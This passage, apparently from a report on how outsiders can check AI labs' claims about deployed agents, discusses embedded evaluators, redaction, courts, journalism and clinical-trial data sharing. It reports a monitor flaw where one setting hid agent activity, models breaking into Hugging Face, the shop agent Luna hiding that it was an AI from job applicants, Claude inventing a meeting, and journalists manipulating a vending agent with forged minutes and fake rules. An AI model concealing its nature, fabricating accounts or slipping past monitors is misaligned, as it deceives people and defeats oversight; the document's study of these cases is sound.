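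No credential can expose an accomplice, because an accomplice is a real person. The team could reduce the influence of accomplices by having a program in the enclave choose at random whom to approach. Suppose 50 of the app's 100,000 members in a city are secretly helping the team. If 5% of strangers respond with interest, the agents would have to approach about 25,300 members to get 1,277 matches. Only about 13 of the members approached would be accomplices, so even if all of them responded, they could account for only that many of the 355 phone numbers.

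Random selection is harder on a real dating app because the app usually decides which profiles a user sees. It would work better for a test like the one with the piano tuner. The lab could choose 200 tuners from a national register by lottery. It would then have to recruit a large share of the register beforehand to skew the result much.

But random selection doesn't exclude bots. On the dating apps that Anthropic described, a random draw would have produced mostly Claude personas. The team would need both a random draw and a check that each match is a person, and a few accomplices could still get through. A checker would need to know a match's name to find out whether he was a friend of the team.

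## Who may inspect the identifiable records, and who decides what they publish?

In a confidential inspection, a lab lets a few outsiders who are bound to secrecy read its raw records, and they publish a conclusion without identifying anyone. A DateBench inspector could read a random sample of conversations from the sealed log, look for links between the matches and the researchers, phone some of the matches and write a short report.

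Readers couldn't repeat the inspector's work, so they would have to trust that he could recognise an invented chat, which most people can't do. They would also have to trust that he had no reason to please the team, that the team had shown him everything he needed, and that he could have published his report even if he had found the claim false.

### Evaluators inside the labs

AI companies have begun to give outsiders access of this kind, but so far only to check the safety of their models, not to check claims about what agents did among the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which evaluators work in a company's offices with roughly the same access as its own risk staff. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own agents. METR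 found that changing one setting would mislabel an agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it. Someone without such access would have had great trouble spotting this flaw.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't run the model involved, and there was so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

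In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
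| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

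Transluce, a non-profit research lab, sets out the terms of its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work on OpenAI's premises, using OpenAI's devices, and OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. They can take disputes to a contact at the company, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive their complete findings.

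The public will receive less information than the evaluators do. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for cuts. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential evidence, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

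OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit, but it makes little sense for a deployment claim, because the only way to fix a wrong total is to correct it in public.

These terms protect OpenAI's secrets in some detail but don't cover the data of users and bystanders. Transluce's announcement doesn't mention either group, and none of the headings in OpenAI's protocols concerns personal data. Yet Transluce will read many transcripts, and Apollo will study how models behave in internal use. The published terms don't make clear whether an assessor who comes across a stranger's medical history may copy it into their notes, or whether anyone has to tell the stranger.

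Critics have focused on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that nobody can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

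An inspector checking a deployment claim would benefit from talking freely to staff, since one of them might mention eight unreported trials or a colleague who rewrote the agent's chat-up lines. Letting him search all of the company's Slack is harder to justify because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a company's message channels mix safety matters with unrelated personal information. He would read about many people who had nothing to do with the claim.

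### Control over the report

Labs have sometimes had a veto over what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Readers therefore knew that METR might have made damaging findings that the post left out.

The labs tried to keep much of this control even after promising evaluators editorial independence, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The labs discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both labs still wanted strict control on 5 October, and that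 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by the 8th.

Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. However, it said it keeps a right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts.

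Reuters' sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of what they said. The reply's exception for newcomers also matters, because the public has the most reason to trust an inspector with no earlier ties to the lab.

A veto distorts the public's view even if labs seldom use it. Suppose ten labs each invite inspectors to check a claim, and the inspectors find that three of the claims are false. If those three labs block the reports, readers see seven confirmations and no failures. Charnock and colleagues would prefer a guarantee that labs can't block findings, but they also discuss a compromise in which a lab that blocked the findings would still have to disclose the inspection's purpose and dates. Readers could then see that three inspections had produced no report.

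### Who counts as independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. The standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest. Transluce's own *Independence and Transparency Policy* bars anyone who works for an AI developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems.

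The policy also discloses that 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025 came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI. These were all unrestricted donations, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Readers can use these figures to judge Transluce's independence for themselves rather than take its word for it.

Joe Bak-Coleman doesn't think disclosure is enough. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that many of the Forum's members depend on the same donors as the AI industry and exchange staff with it. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he finds gaps in the AEF-1 standard. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating a salary with the lab under evaluation. The standard also can't stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of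 being invited back.

Charnock and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that excluding everyone with a past connection to an AI company would be impractical because very few people have the expertise. They suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job at a lab they assessed. Their point about expertise is persuasive for studies of how models train, but much less so for deployment claims. Checking 355 phone numbers takes patience and some statistics. A fraud examiner or retired auditor with no connection to an AI lab could do most of it, and would have less reason to care about being invited back.

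### Privacy cuts and trade-secret cuts

Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of "intellectual property and other non-public information". That wording could cover a training method, a stranger's phone number or an embarrassing failure. In its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks labs to accept narrower grounds, which it lists separately: intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. It would also limit the time a lab has to request redactions.

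A lab can choose to disclose its own secrets, but it can't waive someone else's privacy. Removing a lab's secrets can also weaken the evidence more than removing a bystander's name. If an inspector removes the name of Ruth Calder, the invented piano tuner, readers can still learn that the inspector confirmed her 18% discount. But if the lab removes the agent's prompt, readers may never learn that a person wrote the argument that persuaded her. One of Reuters' sources described the same difficulty in safety evaluations, where information that labs consider crucial intellectual property can also be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

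The inspector, not the lab, should therefore make the privacy cuts, because a lab may want to publish an appealing conversation that the inspector would cut. The lab should have to request each trade-secret cut in writing. The inspector should mark the reason for every cut in the published report and state whether it affects the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four AI companies, didn't do this for every omission, according to Charnock and colleagues.

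The Forum's letter also leaves a gap in checking deployment claims, because it would let labs limit evaluators' access to protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. An evaluator studying a training method can usually work without that data, but for an inspector checking DateBench, the third parties' data is the evidence, so a lab could use the exception to keep him from seeing anything useful.

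If an inspector sees the identifiable records, his notes create a new risk. Charnock and colleagues note that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's confidential report on a data breach. A court could also demand an inspector's notes, so he should identify conversations by code and leave any list of names in the secure room. Since the lab could tamper with a list kept on its premises, an escrow agent should hold a sealed copy.

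### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Courts can also make a lab hand over the conversations themselves. The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details.

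OpenAI argued that this would invade its users' privacy for almost no benefit, because more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. By that figure, fewer than 2,000 were relevant. The news organisations replied that OpenAI would remove the identities itself, and that a protective order limited who could see the logs and how they could use them. They also wanted the conversations that didn't contain their articles, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT.

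The news organisations had the better argument about evidence. If OpenAI had chosen the conversations using its own search, the news organisations would have had to trust that search and couldn't have calculated from the results how common copying was. OpenAI was right that most of the people exposed had no connection to the dispute. If de-identification failed in one conversation in a thousand, 20,000 conversations would still identify someone. But a limited group of lawyers and experts would read the conversations under a court order, which is much less dangerous than publishing them.

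Wang refused to reconsider the order in December 2025, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in January 2026. He distinguished the case from one about secretly recorded phone calls because ChatGPT's users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

That reasoning doesn't extend to the relatives, colleagues and former partners whom users wrote about. It would be even weaker for the messages that DateBench's matches sent because they thought they were talking to a human. Nobody in the case represented the people users wrote about, and the court had earlier refused to let a ChatGPT user join it to argue for users' privacy. A judge who orders a lab to produce an agent's records could appoint a lawyer to speak for the bystanders.

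Courts are of little use to a sceptic who only doubts a number. He would need a legal claim against the DateBench team before he could ask for its records, and wanting to know whether the team told the truth doesn't give him a legal claim.

### Researchers chosen by a regulator

European law allows some outside researchers to obtain a company's data without suing it. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research and explain how they will protect personal data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. If the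 regulator approves the application, it requires the company to provide the data, inside a secure environment where necessary.

The company has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data. Privacy isn't a ground for amendment, because the regulator already considered it when vetting the researcher. Researchers must make their results public free of charge, and Article 40 gives the company no right to approve them.

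The detailed rules for this process took effect only in October 2025. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which another part of Article 40 covers.

An AI lab has these duties only for a service that the Commission has designated, so the duties generally wouldn't cover the logs of an agent that a customer runs through an API. But agents that approach people on a large social network leave records there that the lab can't edit. A vetted researcher studying undisclosed AI accounts could ask the network how many people those accounts had contacted, then compare the answer with the lab's figure. Someone who only wanted to check one lab's claim would probably have trouble showing that the research concerned a systemic risk.

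### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues at New York University released a browser extension called Ad Observer. Volunteers who installed it sent the researchers the ads they saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanations for showing them. The researchers published the political ads in a database, the Ad Observatory, which let outsiders study how campaigns targeted voters and look for political ads that Facebook had failed to label.

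Facebook demanded that they stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. This also cut off their access to Facebook's tools for studying advertisements. The company argued that the extension collected data about people who hadn't installed it or consented. It also cited its duties under a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

Facebook had reason to be nervous about researchers. Some years earlier, about 270,000 people had installed an academic's personality quiz, which also collected data about their friends. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. Facebook would have been right to refuse the quiz access to the friends' profiles, because the friends were bystanders.

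In the NYU case, the people whose data concerned Facebook turned out to be advertisers, whose names already appeared on the ads they had paid to run. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about users' friends. Samuel Levine, then the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order didn't bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He added that Facebook had broken a promise to contact the agency in advance, and that he hoped the company was not using privacy as "a pretext to advance other aims".

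Levine's letter refuted Facebook's legal excuse but couldn't show its managers' motives. They may have sincerely feared another scandal. They also had an interest in stopping research that exposed failures in how Facebook handled political advertising, and that interest could easily have helped convince them that the fear was justified.

### Telling a reason from a pretext

Outsiders can't know a lab's motives for withholding records, so they should compare what it withholds with what privacy requires. It is easiest to start with records that contain no personal data. If a team withholds its prompts, its code and the number of trials it ran, as well as its chats, privacy doesn't explain the additional withholding. The team may be protecting trade secrets, but it should then say so.

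A lab should also be able to say who would be hurt and how. Outsiders can assess an answer like "A neighbour could recognise the tuner and learn about her husband's dialysis." Facebook's reference to people who hadn't consented sounded alarming, but those people turned out to be advertisers.

What the lab offers instead also matters. A lab worried about bystanders should be willing to let an inspector read a small sample in a secure room, or choose another inspector from several proposed by the app or a privacy charity. In 2020 Surgisphere, citing confidentiality, refused to let outside auditors examine the hospital data behind two prominent medical papers, and their authors retracted them. But an offer is of little use if it can't settle the question. OpenAI's proposed search would have protected millions of users but left the news organisations unable to measure how often ChatGPT copied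 them.

Inconsistent appeals to privacy are another warning sign. A lab that publishes its agent's wittiest conversations but cites privacy when someone asks about the failures is protecting its reputation, since the people in both deserve the same privacy. A team that keeps all 1,277 chats to train its next agent can't easily argue that letting one more person read them, bound to secrecy, would be too intrusive.

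These comparisons are fairer if the lab sets its rules before it knows the results. Along with the trial plan, it could publish which records it will show an inspector, what it may ask the inspector to cut, and who will settle disputes. A lab that first raises concerns about bystanders after a sceptic asks for the records deserves less benefit of the doubt.

Some refusals to let an inspector read the records will still be justified. Suppose an agent answers messages for a domestic-violence helpline that has promised callers that nobody else will read them. Letting even one careful inspector read the messages would break that promise, and a caller whose partner works for the inspector's firm could be in danger. The lab should refuse the inspection, but it can still publish its prompts and its plan. It should also stop advertising a success rate that it can't let anyone check.

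## How do journalists check a claim without naming the people in it?

A journalist can investigate a lab's claim without an invitation, and has no contract that lets the lab cut the article. She can also keep the people involved anonymous. If she finds one of DateBench's matches, she can learn his name, read the chat on his phone and ask whether he suspected a bot, then publish only that a man who had used the app showed her his messages. Readers can't check any of this, so they have to trust her and her editors.

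### Rules for unnamed sources

Large news organisations publish rules for using unnamed sources, meant to justify readers' trust. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, lets its reporters use unnamed sources only for information, not opinion, and only if the information is vital to the story and nobody will provide it on the record. The source must be reliable and in a position to know. A manager must learn who the source is, approve the material, and keep the source's identity as secret as the reporter does. The AP normally wants a second source, and it tells readers why the first one asked for anonymity. The New York Times also requires at least one editor to know who each unnamed source is.

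The Washington Post learned the value of such rules in 1981. Janet Cooke had written a story about an eight-year-old heroin addict, and her editors had not insisted on knowing who he was. The story won a Pulitzer Prize, and days later Cooke admitted that she had made the boy up. This kind of invention is much harder when an editor knows the source's name, but it also means that one more person knows who the source is.

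A reporter's promise of anonymity has legal limits. American courts can sometimes order reporters to identify a source, and in 2005 Judith Miller of The New York Times spent 85 days in jail after refusing. A reporter checking a deployment claim should therefore keep as few names as possible in her notes, as a confidential inspector should.

How a reporter finds people to interview matters as much as whether she names them. If a lab introduces her to three satisfied customers, she still doesn't know whether its other customers are satisfied. In 2014 Rolling Stone published a student's account of a gang rape without interviewing three friends who she said had met her that night. The reporter had relied on the student to put her in touch with them. The friends later contradicted important parts of the account, and the magazine retracted the story. The reporter had meant to be considerate to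 the student, but she could have found the friends herself without being any less considerate.

The reporter then compares what people tell her with records the lab doesn't control. A job applicant's phone shows when a call came in and how long it lasted, and an email may carry a DKIM signature from the sender's mail server. Sometimes the records are enough on their own, as when Willison reconstructed the email to Rob Pike from public files.

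Before publishing, the journalist asks the lab to respond. The lab may correct a mistake or confirm part of the story, as Anthropic did when Reuters asked about its control over evaluators' reports. She should also tell readers what she couldn't confirm, so they can judge how much to believe. For example, she could write "Two former employees described eight unreported trials, and we have not seen records of them" instead of the more exciting "DateBench hid eight trials".

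### The shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) describes how the company signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices, advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone.

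NBC News used documents and interviews with company staff and workers to report that Luna had interviewed about 20 applicants without volunteering that it was an AI. According to The Next Web, it offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Luna explained that mentioning AI in the job listing would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role".

Documents and staff can support the claim that Luna conducted the interviews, and applicants who were hired can describe their own calls. But they may remember the strange interview as a funny story, while rejected applicants may feel that a machine wasted their time. The Next Web reports that Luna turned down computer science students for lacking retail experience, but it quotes none of them. Its readers can't tell whether anyone told those students that an AI had interviewed them.

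A reporter could use rejected applicants to check whether Andon Labs's records are complete. If she found five of them through a local group for job-seekers, and the company showed her its full list of applicants in confidence, she could look for the five names without telling the company who had spoken to her. If the company had deleted half of the rejected applicants at random, the chance that all five would still be on the list would be only about 3%.

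Most of the people named in the coverage had little to lose. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, speaks for the company. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) named the store lead in April, when the shop was a novelty. John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, checked the shop by trying to buy something.

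Customers are supposed to pick up a blue telephone and order from Luna. When the two visited in June, Luna was offline and the employee wasn't authorized to take payment. They exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, but the payment links it sent failed. The mugs they eventually received were broken. Nobody at Andon Labs had chosen them or prepared the shop for them, so their account is good evidence of how the shop treated at least one pair of customers.

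Interviewing the agent was less useful. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna took credit for the strategic decisions while mentioning advisers at Andon Labs. A language model's account of its own work can't establish how much the advisers did, particularly as Claude had invented a meeting with Anthropic's security team in the earlier shop. When someone asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's, the shop's website instead offered Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name that described the division of labour.

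### The firing

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. TIME headlined the story *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), which seems to overstate Claude's role in the decision. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs staff told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit.

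Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that Luna at first recommended only a formal warning, and agreed to dismissal after more prompting. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought the people who started the project seemed to have led Luna to the decision. Andon Labs itself wrote that Luna had "needed a nudge", but outsiders can't tell whether the prompts amounted to an instruction without seeing them in full.

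Pirate Wires (2026) sent reporters to the shop that weekend, and an employee they did not name confirmed the firing. His confirmation is valuable because the reporters found him by walking in. He could confirm that his colleague was unreliable and had been fired, but presumably not what Andon Labs had typed to Luna.

Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which draws on TIME's reporting, says that other employees found having an AI boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". Both accounts can be true, since one person can enjoy a job that another hates. But someone who read only one of the articles would get a one-sided idea of what it is like to work for Luna.

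The reporters withheld the dismissed employee's name, but this didn't protect the person very well. Luna had hired only three people before the firing, so a regular customer could probably work out who had gone. That customer could then read about the employee's late arrivals, an unauthorised trip to buy snacks with the company card, and a former colleague's opinion that the person was really strange to work with. Under the AP's rules, a reporter could have used the unnamed colleague to confirm the firing but not to pass on that opinion, which had no bearing on whether the claim was true.

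Such an employee isn't quite a bystander. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, and that they know their manager is an AI. But someone who agrees to work in an experimental shop hasn't necessarily agreed to have their attendance record discussed in the international press.

Andon Labs also benefits from the attention. The shop's home page, written in the name of "Luna, Owner", lists Andon Market's appearances in The New York Times, USA Today and NBC News. Barmann admitted that he was helping the company by covering what might be a stunt. Andon Labs reported that the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200 and that Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom. Embarrassing admissions like these are normally easier to believe than a company's boasts, but that is less true here because Andon Labs is in the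 business of finding out how agents fail, and a striking failure brings it publicity.

Later visitors can't repeat the test exactly, because Luna now runs on a different model from the one that handled the firing. A producer for the radio station KQED went to the shop and talked to its employees for the station's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, which came out in December 2026. By then the screen on the counter showed the model as Claude Fable 5.2.

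### A vending machine in the newsroom

The Wall Street Journal avoided having to find participants by using its own staff. In mid-November 2025 it accepted Anthropic's offer to be the first outsider to try a newer version of the Project Vend shopkeeper. Joanna Stern described the result in an article that To Vima also carried. The agent, Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and took requests from nearly 70 journalists on Slack. The machine had no sensors, so Stern loaded it, logged its contents and bolted a camera to the top.

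The journalists tried to ruin the business. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. After more than 140 messages between them, it gave in and declared a free-for-all. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it and demanded that it stop charging for goods, so Claudius set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

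Anthropic and Andon Labs then replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour Cash restored order until Long produced forged board minutes suspending its powers. Stern could read the private chat in which the two agents discussed the minutes and gave in.

The journalists' account is strong evidence that the reported events happened, because they wrote the messages that fooled Claudius, received the goods and had no reason to help Anthropic look competent. They could also catch Claudius's false statements on the spot. One morning Stern found a colleague searching beside the machine for cash that Claudius said it had left there.

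The trial was much weaker evidence of how often such an agent would fail elsewhere, because few shops have 70 customers who ask difficult questions for a living and have a professional interest in getting an amusing answer. The journalists also could not fairly compare the two versions. The second had a better model and a supervisor, but its customers had just spent a week learning how to cheat the first.

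Journalists also can't tell why an agent failed just from using it. Anthropic and Andon Labs said that Claudius may have lost track of its instructions because its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, had filled up. The journalists saw it fail after long conversations, which fits this explanation, but they couldn't test the explanation without control over the system. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told Stern that this model had fewer guardrails than the versions customers use, so the newsroom couldn't learn from its own experience how those versions would have behaved.

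Even so, the arrangement is worth copying. The participants knew what they had agreed to, and the article named them. A dating-app company could invite a newsroom to test its agents in the same way, although reporters who know that some matches are bots would be poor substitutes for people looking for a partner.

### The CRISPR-like discovery

Reporters had much less to work with when the disputed events took place on Anthropic's computers. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, describes the find as an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses. Its function was still unknown in early October.

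In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), first published by The New York Times, an expert at the University of Copenhagen complains that Anthropic's finding matched his team's work, which the team had been sharing with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research there, called it "essentially the same finding" as the team's unpublished work. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than Anthropic had suggested.

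Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. If both statements are true, the Copenhagen chats could not have reached the agents through training or through the biology team, the two most obvious routes. The two groups may have found the same pattern independently, as scientists with similar data often do.

Reporters could check the Copenhagen researchers' account fairly well. The researchers can show a journalist their own chats and dated notes, and an outside biologist can compare the two findings in confidence. This could establish that the researchers had the result first and had described it to Claude, but it would not show how Anthropic's agents arrived at theirs.

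Outsiders could not check Anthropic's two statements. They would need the training data to test the first and the records of who had opened which conversations to test the second, and Anthropic holds both. The second statement also covers only the biology team, while some of Anthropic's safety staff can trace conversations to individual accounts. There is no evidence that any of them passed on the Copenhagen work.

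Privacy should be less of an obstacle here than in most disputes about agents. The Copenhagen researchers could let an inspector look up who had opened their own conversations, without exposing any other user. The prompts that Anthropic's staff gave the 950 agents would help to test Mestre's explanation. Anthropic may have commercial reasons for withholding them, but they presumably concern DNA sequences rather than people's private lives, so it could hardly cite the privacy of bystanders.

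### Small samples and borrowed access

Journalists usually speak to only a few people, and those who come forward are rarely typical. Suppose a reporter publicly asks DateBench's matches to get in touch, and six of the eight who do had given the agent a phone number. That 75% rate doesn't cast doubt on the team's figure of 27.8%, because someone who gave a number and never got a call has more reason to contact the reporter than someone who stopped replying to the agent after two messages.

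A large number of articles can also rest on very little reporting. Barmann worked from Andon Labs' blog post and a story in Inc. magazine, and Ynet relied heavily on TIME. Most of the facts about the firing came from the lab, so finding the story in ten publications would not mean that ten newsrooms had confirmed it. Pirate Wires' short visit added more independent evidence than another dozen rewrites would have.

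Companies also decide what to show the reporters they invite. Anthropic chose when to offer its vending machine to a newsroom and which version to send. Reporters can't always avoid such offers, because outsiders seldom get to read private chats between agents. But reporters should tell readers who arranged the access and what they requested but didn't receive. They can also turn up as ordinary customers, as Torous and Noorily did.

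None of this solves the problem of people who don't know they were in an experiment. A rejected applicant who gets a reporter's call about Luna may be annoyed to learn that the interviewer was an AI, but probably not much worse. The same kind of call could badly hurt a man who told a DateBench match about his illness, or who hid his dating account from his wife. The reporter can't avoid this by pretending to research dating apps in general, because she would be deceiving someone the DateBench team had already deceived.

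She can make the contact gentler by sending a private message saying she is a journalist looking into an experiment on an app he may have used, and asking whether he wants to know more. He could ignore it without learning which match was a machine, although the message alone might worry him. If the team has promised to tell its matches, she should normally wait until it has done so. If it has no such plan, her message may be his only chance to find out that strangers have his phone number and to ask them to delete it.

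How many people a journalist needs to call depends on what she is trying to show. A few calls could be enough to expose the team if it invented most of the 355 phone numbers. Confirming that nearly all of them are real would take 187 calls, as it would for any other checker, and few editors would approve that much work for a story that a company had told the truth.

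## What can be learned from clinical trial data sharing?

Drug companies have a similar problem to AI labs, because the evidence that a drug works consists of patients' medical records. Hospitals, companies, regulators and journals each do part of the checking, and most of the people involved never learn a patient's name.

### Checks during the trial

Before the first patient joins, the company enters the trial in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The entry lists the planned number of patients, the treatments they will get, and the primary outcome, which is the main measurement used to judge whether the drug worked. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered in advance. Registration lets outsiders ask about a trial whose results never appear, and see whether the company later switched to an outcome that made the drug look better.

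The hospital gives each patient a code, such as 014-023. A patient's doctor writes her blood pressure in her ordinary medical file, and the trial staff copy it onto a form that identifies her only by the code. The company receives the form, while the hospital keeps the list that links codes to names.

A monitor, who usually works for the company or its contractor, then visits the hospital and compares the forms with the medical files, which is called source data verification. The monitor sees patients' names but does not take them out of the hospital. The patients have agreed to this, because the international standard for drug trials requires the consent form to say that monitors and regulators may look at their files. Monitors often check only a sample, concentrating on the entries that matter most.

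Government inspectors, who don't work for the company, can make the same comparison. In a trial of the antibiotic Ketek with more than 24,000 patients, one doctor in Alabama enrolled over 400. During a routine inspection, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that she had invented patients, and a court sentenced her to 57 months in prison. A monitor employed by the company's contractor later told Congress that she had already suspected fraud at the doctor's site. The company still included the trial in its application to the FDA, so it mattered that independent inspectors could also open the files.

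### Access for outsiders

Under its Policy 0070, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. These reports contain mostly totals and analyses, but also short case histories of patients who died or had serious side effects. The agency left publishing complete patient-level datasets to a later phase.

Companies have to anonymise the reports first. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on the anonymisation of clinical reports for the purpose of publication*, they can show that the reports meet three criteria much like the EDPB's tests of isolation, linkage and inference. Otherwise they must assess the risk that somebody will identify a patient, for which the agency recommends a limit of 0.09.

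This limit implies a minimum group size. An attacker who knows that a man took part in the trial, and knows his age and country, has a 1 in k chance of picking his record if k records match that description. To keep 1/k at or below 0.09, at least 12 patients must share each combination of details. Eleven would give 0.0909, just over the limit, though people in the field often round down to 11. If only four patients are 83-year-old men from Portugal, the company can replace exact ages with age bands, and countries with regions, until the group is large enough.

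Few companies did this calculation at first. The European Medicines Agency's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* covers 29 early submissions for drugs that were neither generic nor for rare diseases. In 26 of them, the company described the risk in terms such as "low" or "very low" instead of calculating it. All but one relied on redaction alone. For the cancer drug Darzalex, the company assessed the risk numerically and left parts of the case histories readable.

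Health Canada has released similar reports since 2019, covering some medical devices as well as drugs, and applies the same limit. The European Medicines Agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) gives companies a single form for both schemes to explain how they anonymised the documents. Readers can therefore find out what kinds of detail are missing and why.

The schemes also treat privacy and trade secrets separately. Guidance from the European Medicines Agency has one chapter on anonymising patients and another on commercially confidential information. A company has to justify each passage it wants to withhold as a commercial secret, and the agency can refuse. An inspector reporting on an AI lab would need the same power to refuse the lab's requests to withhold information.

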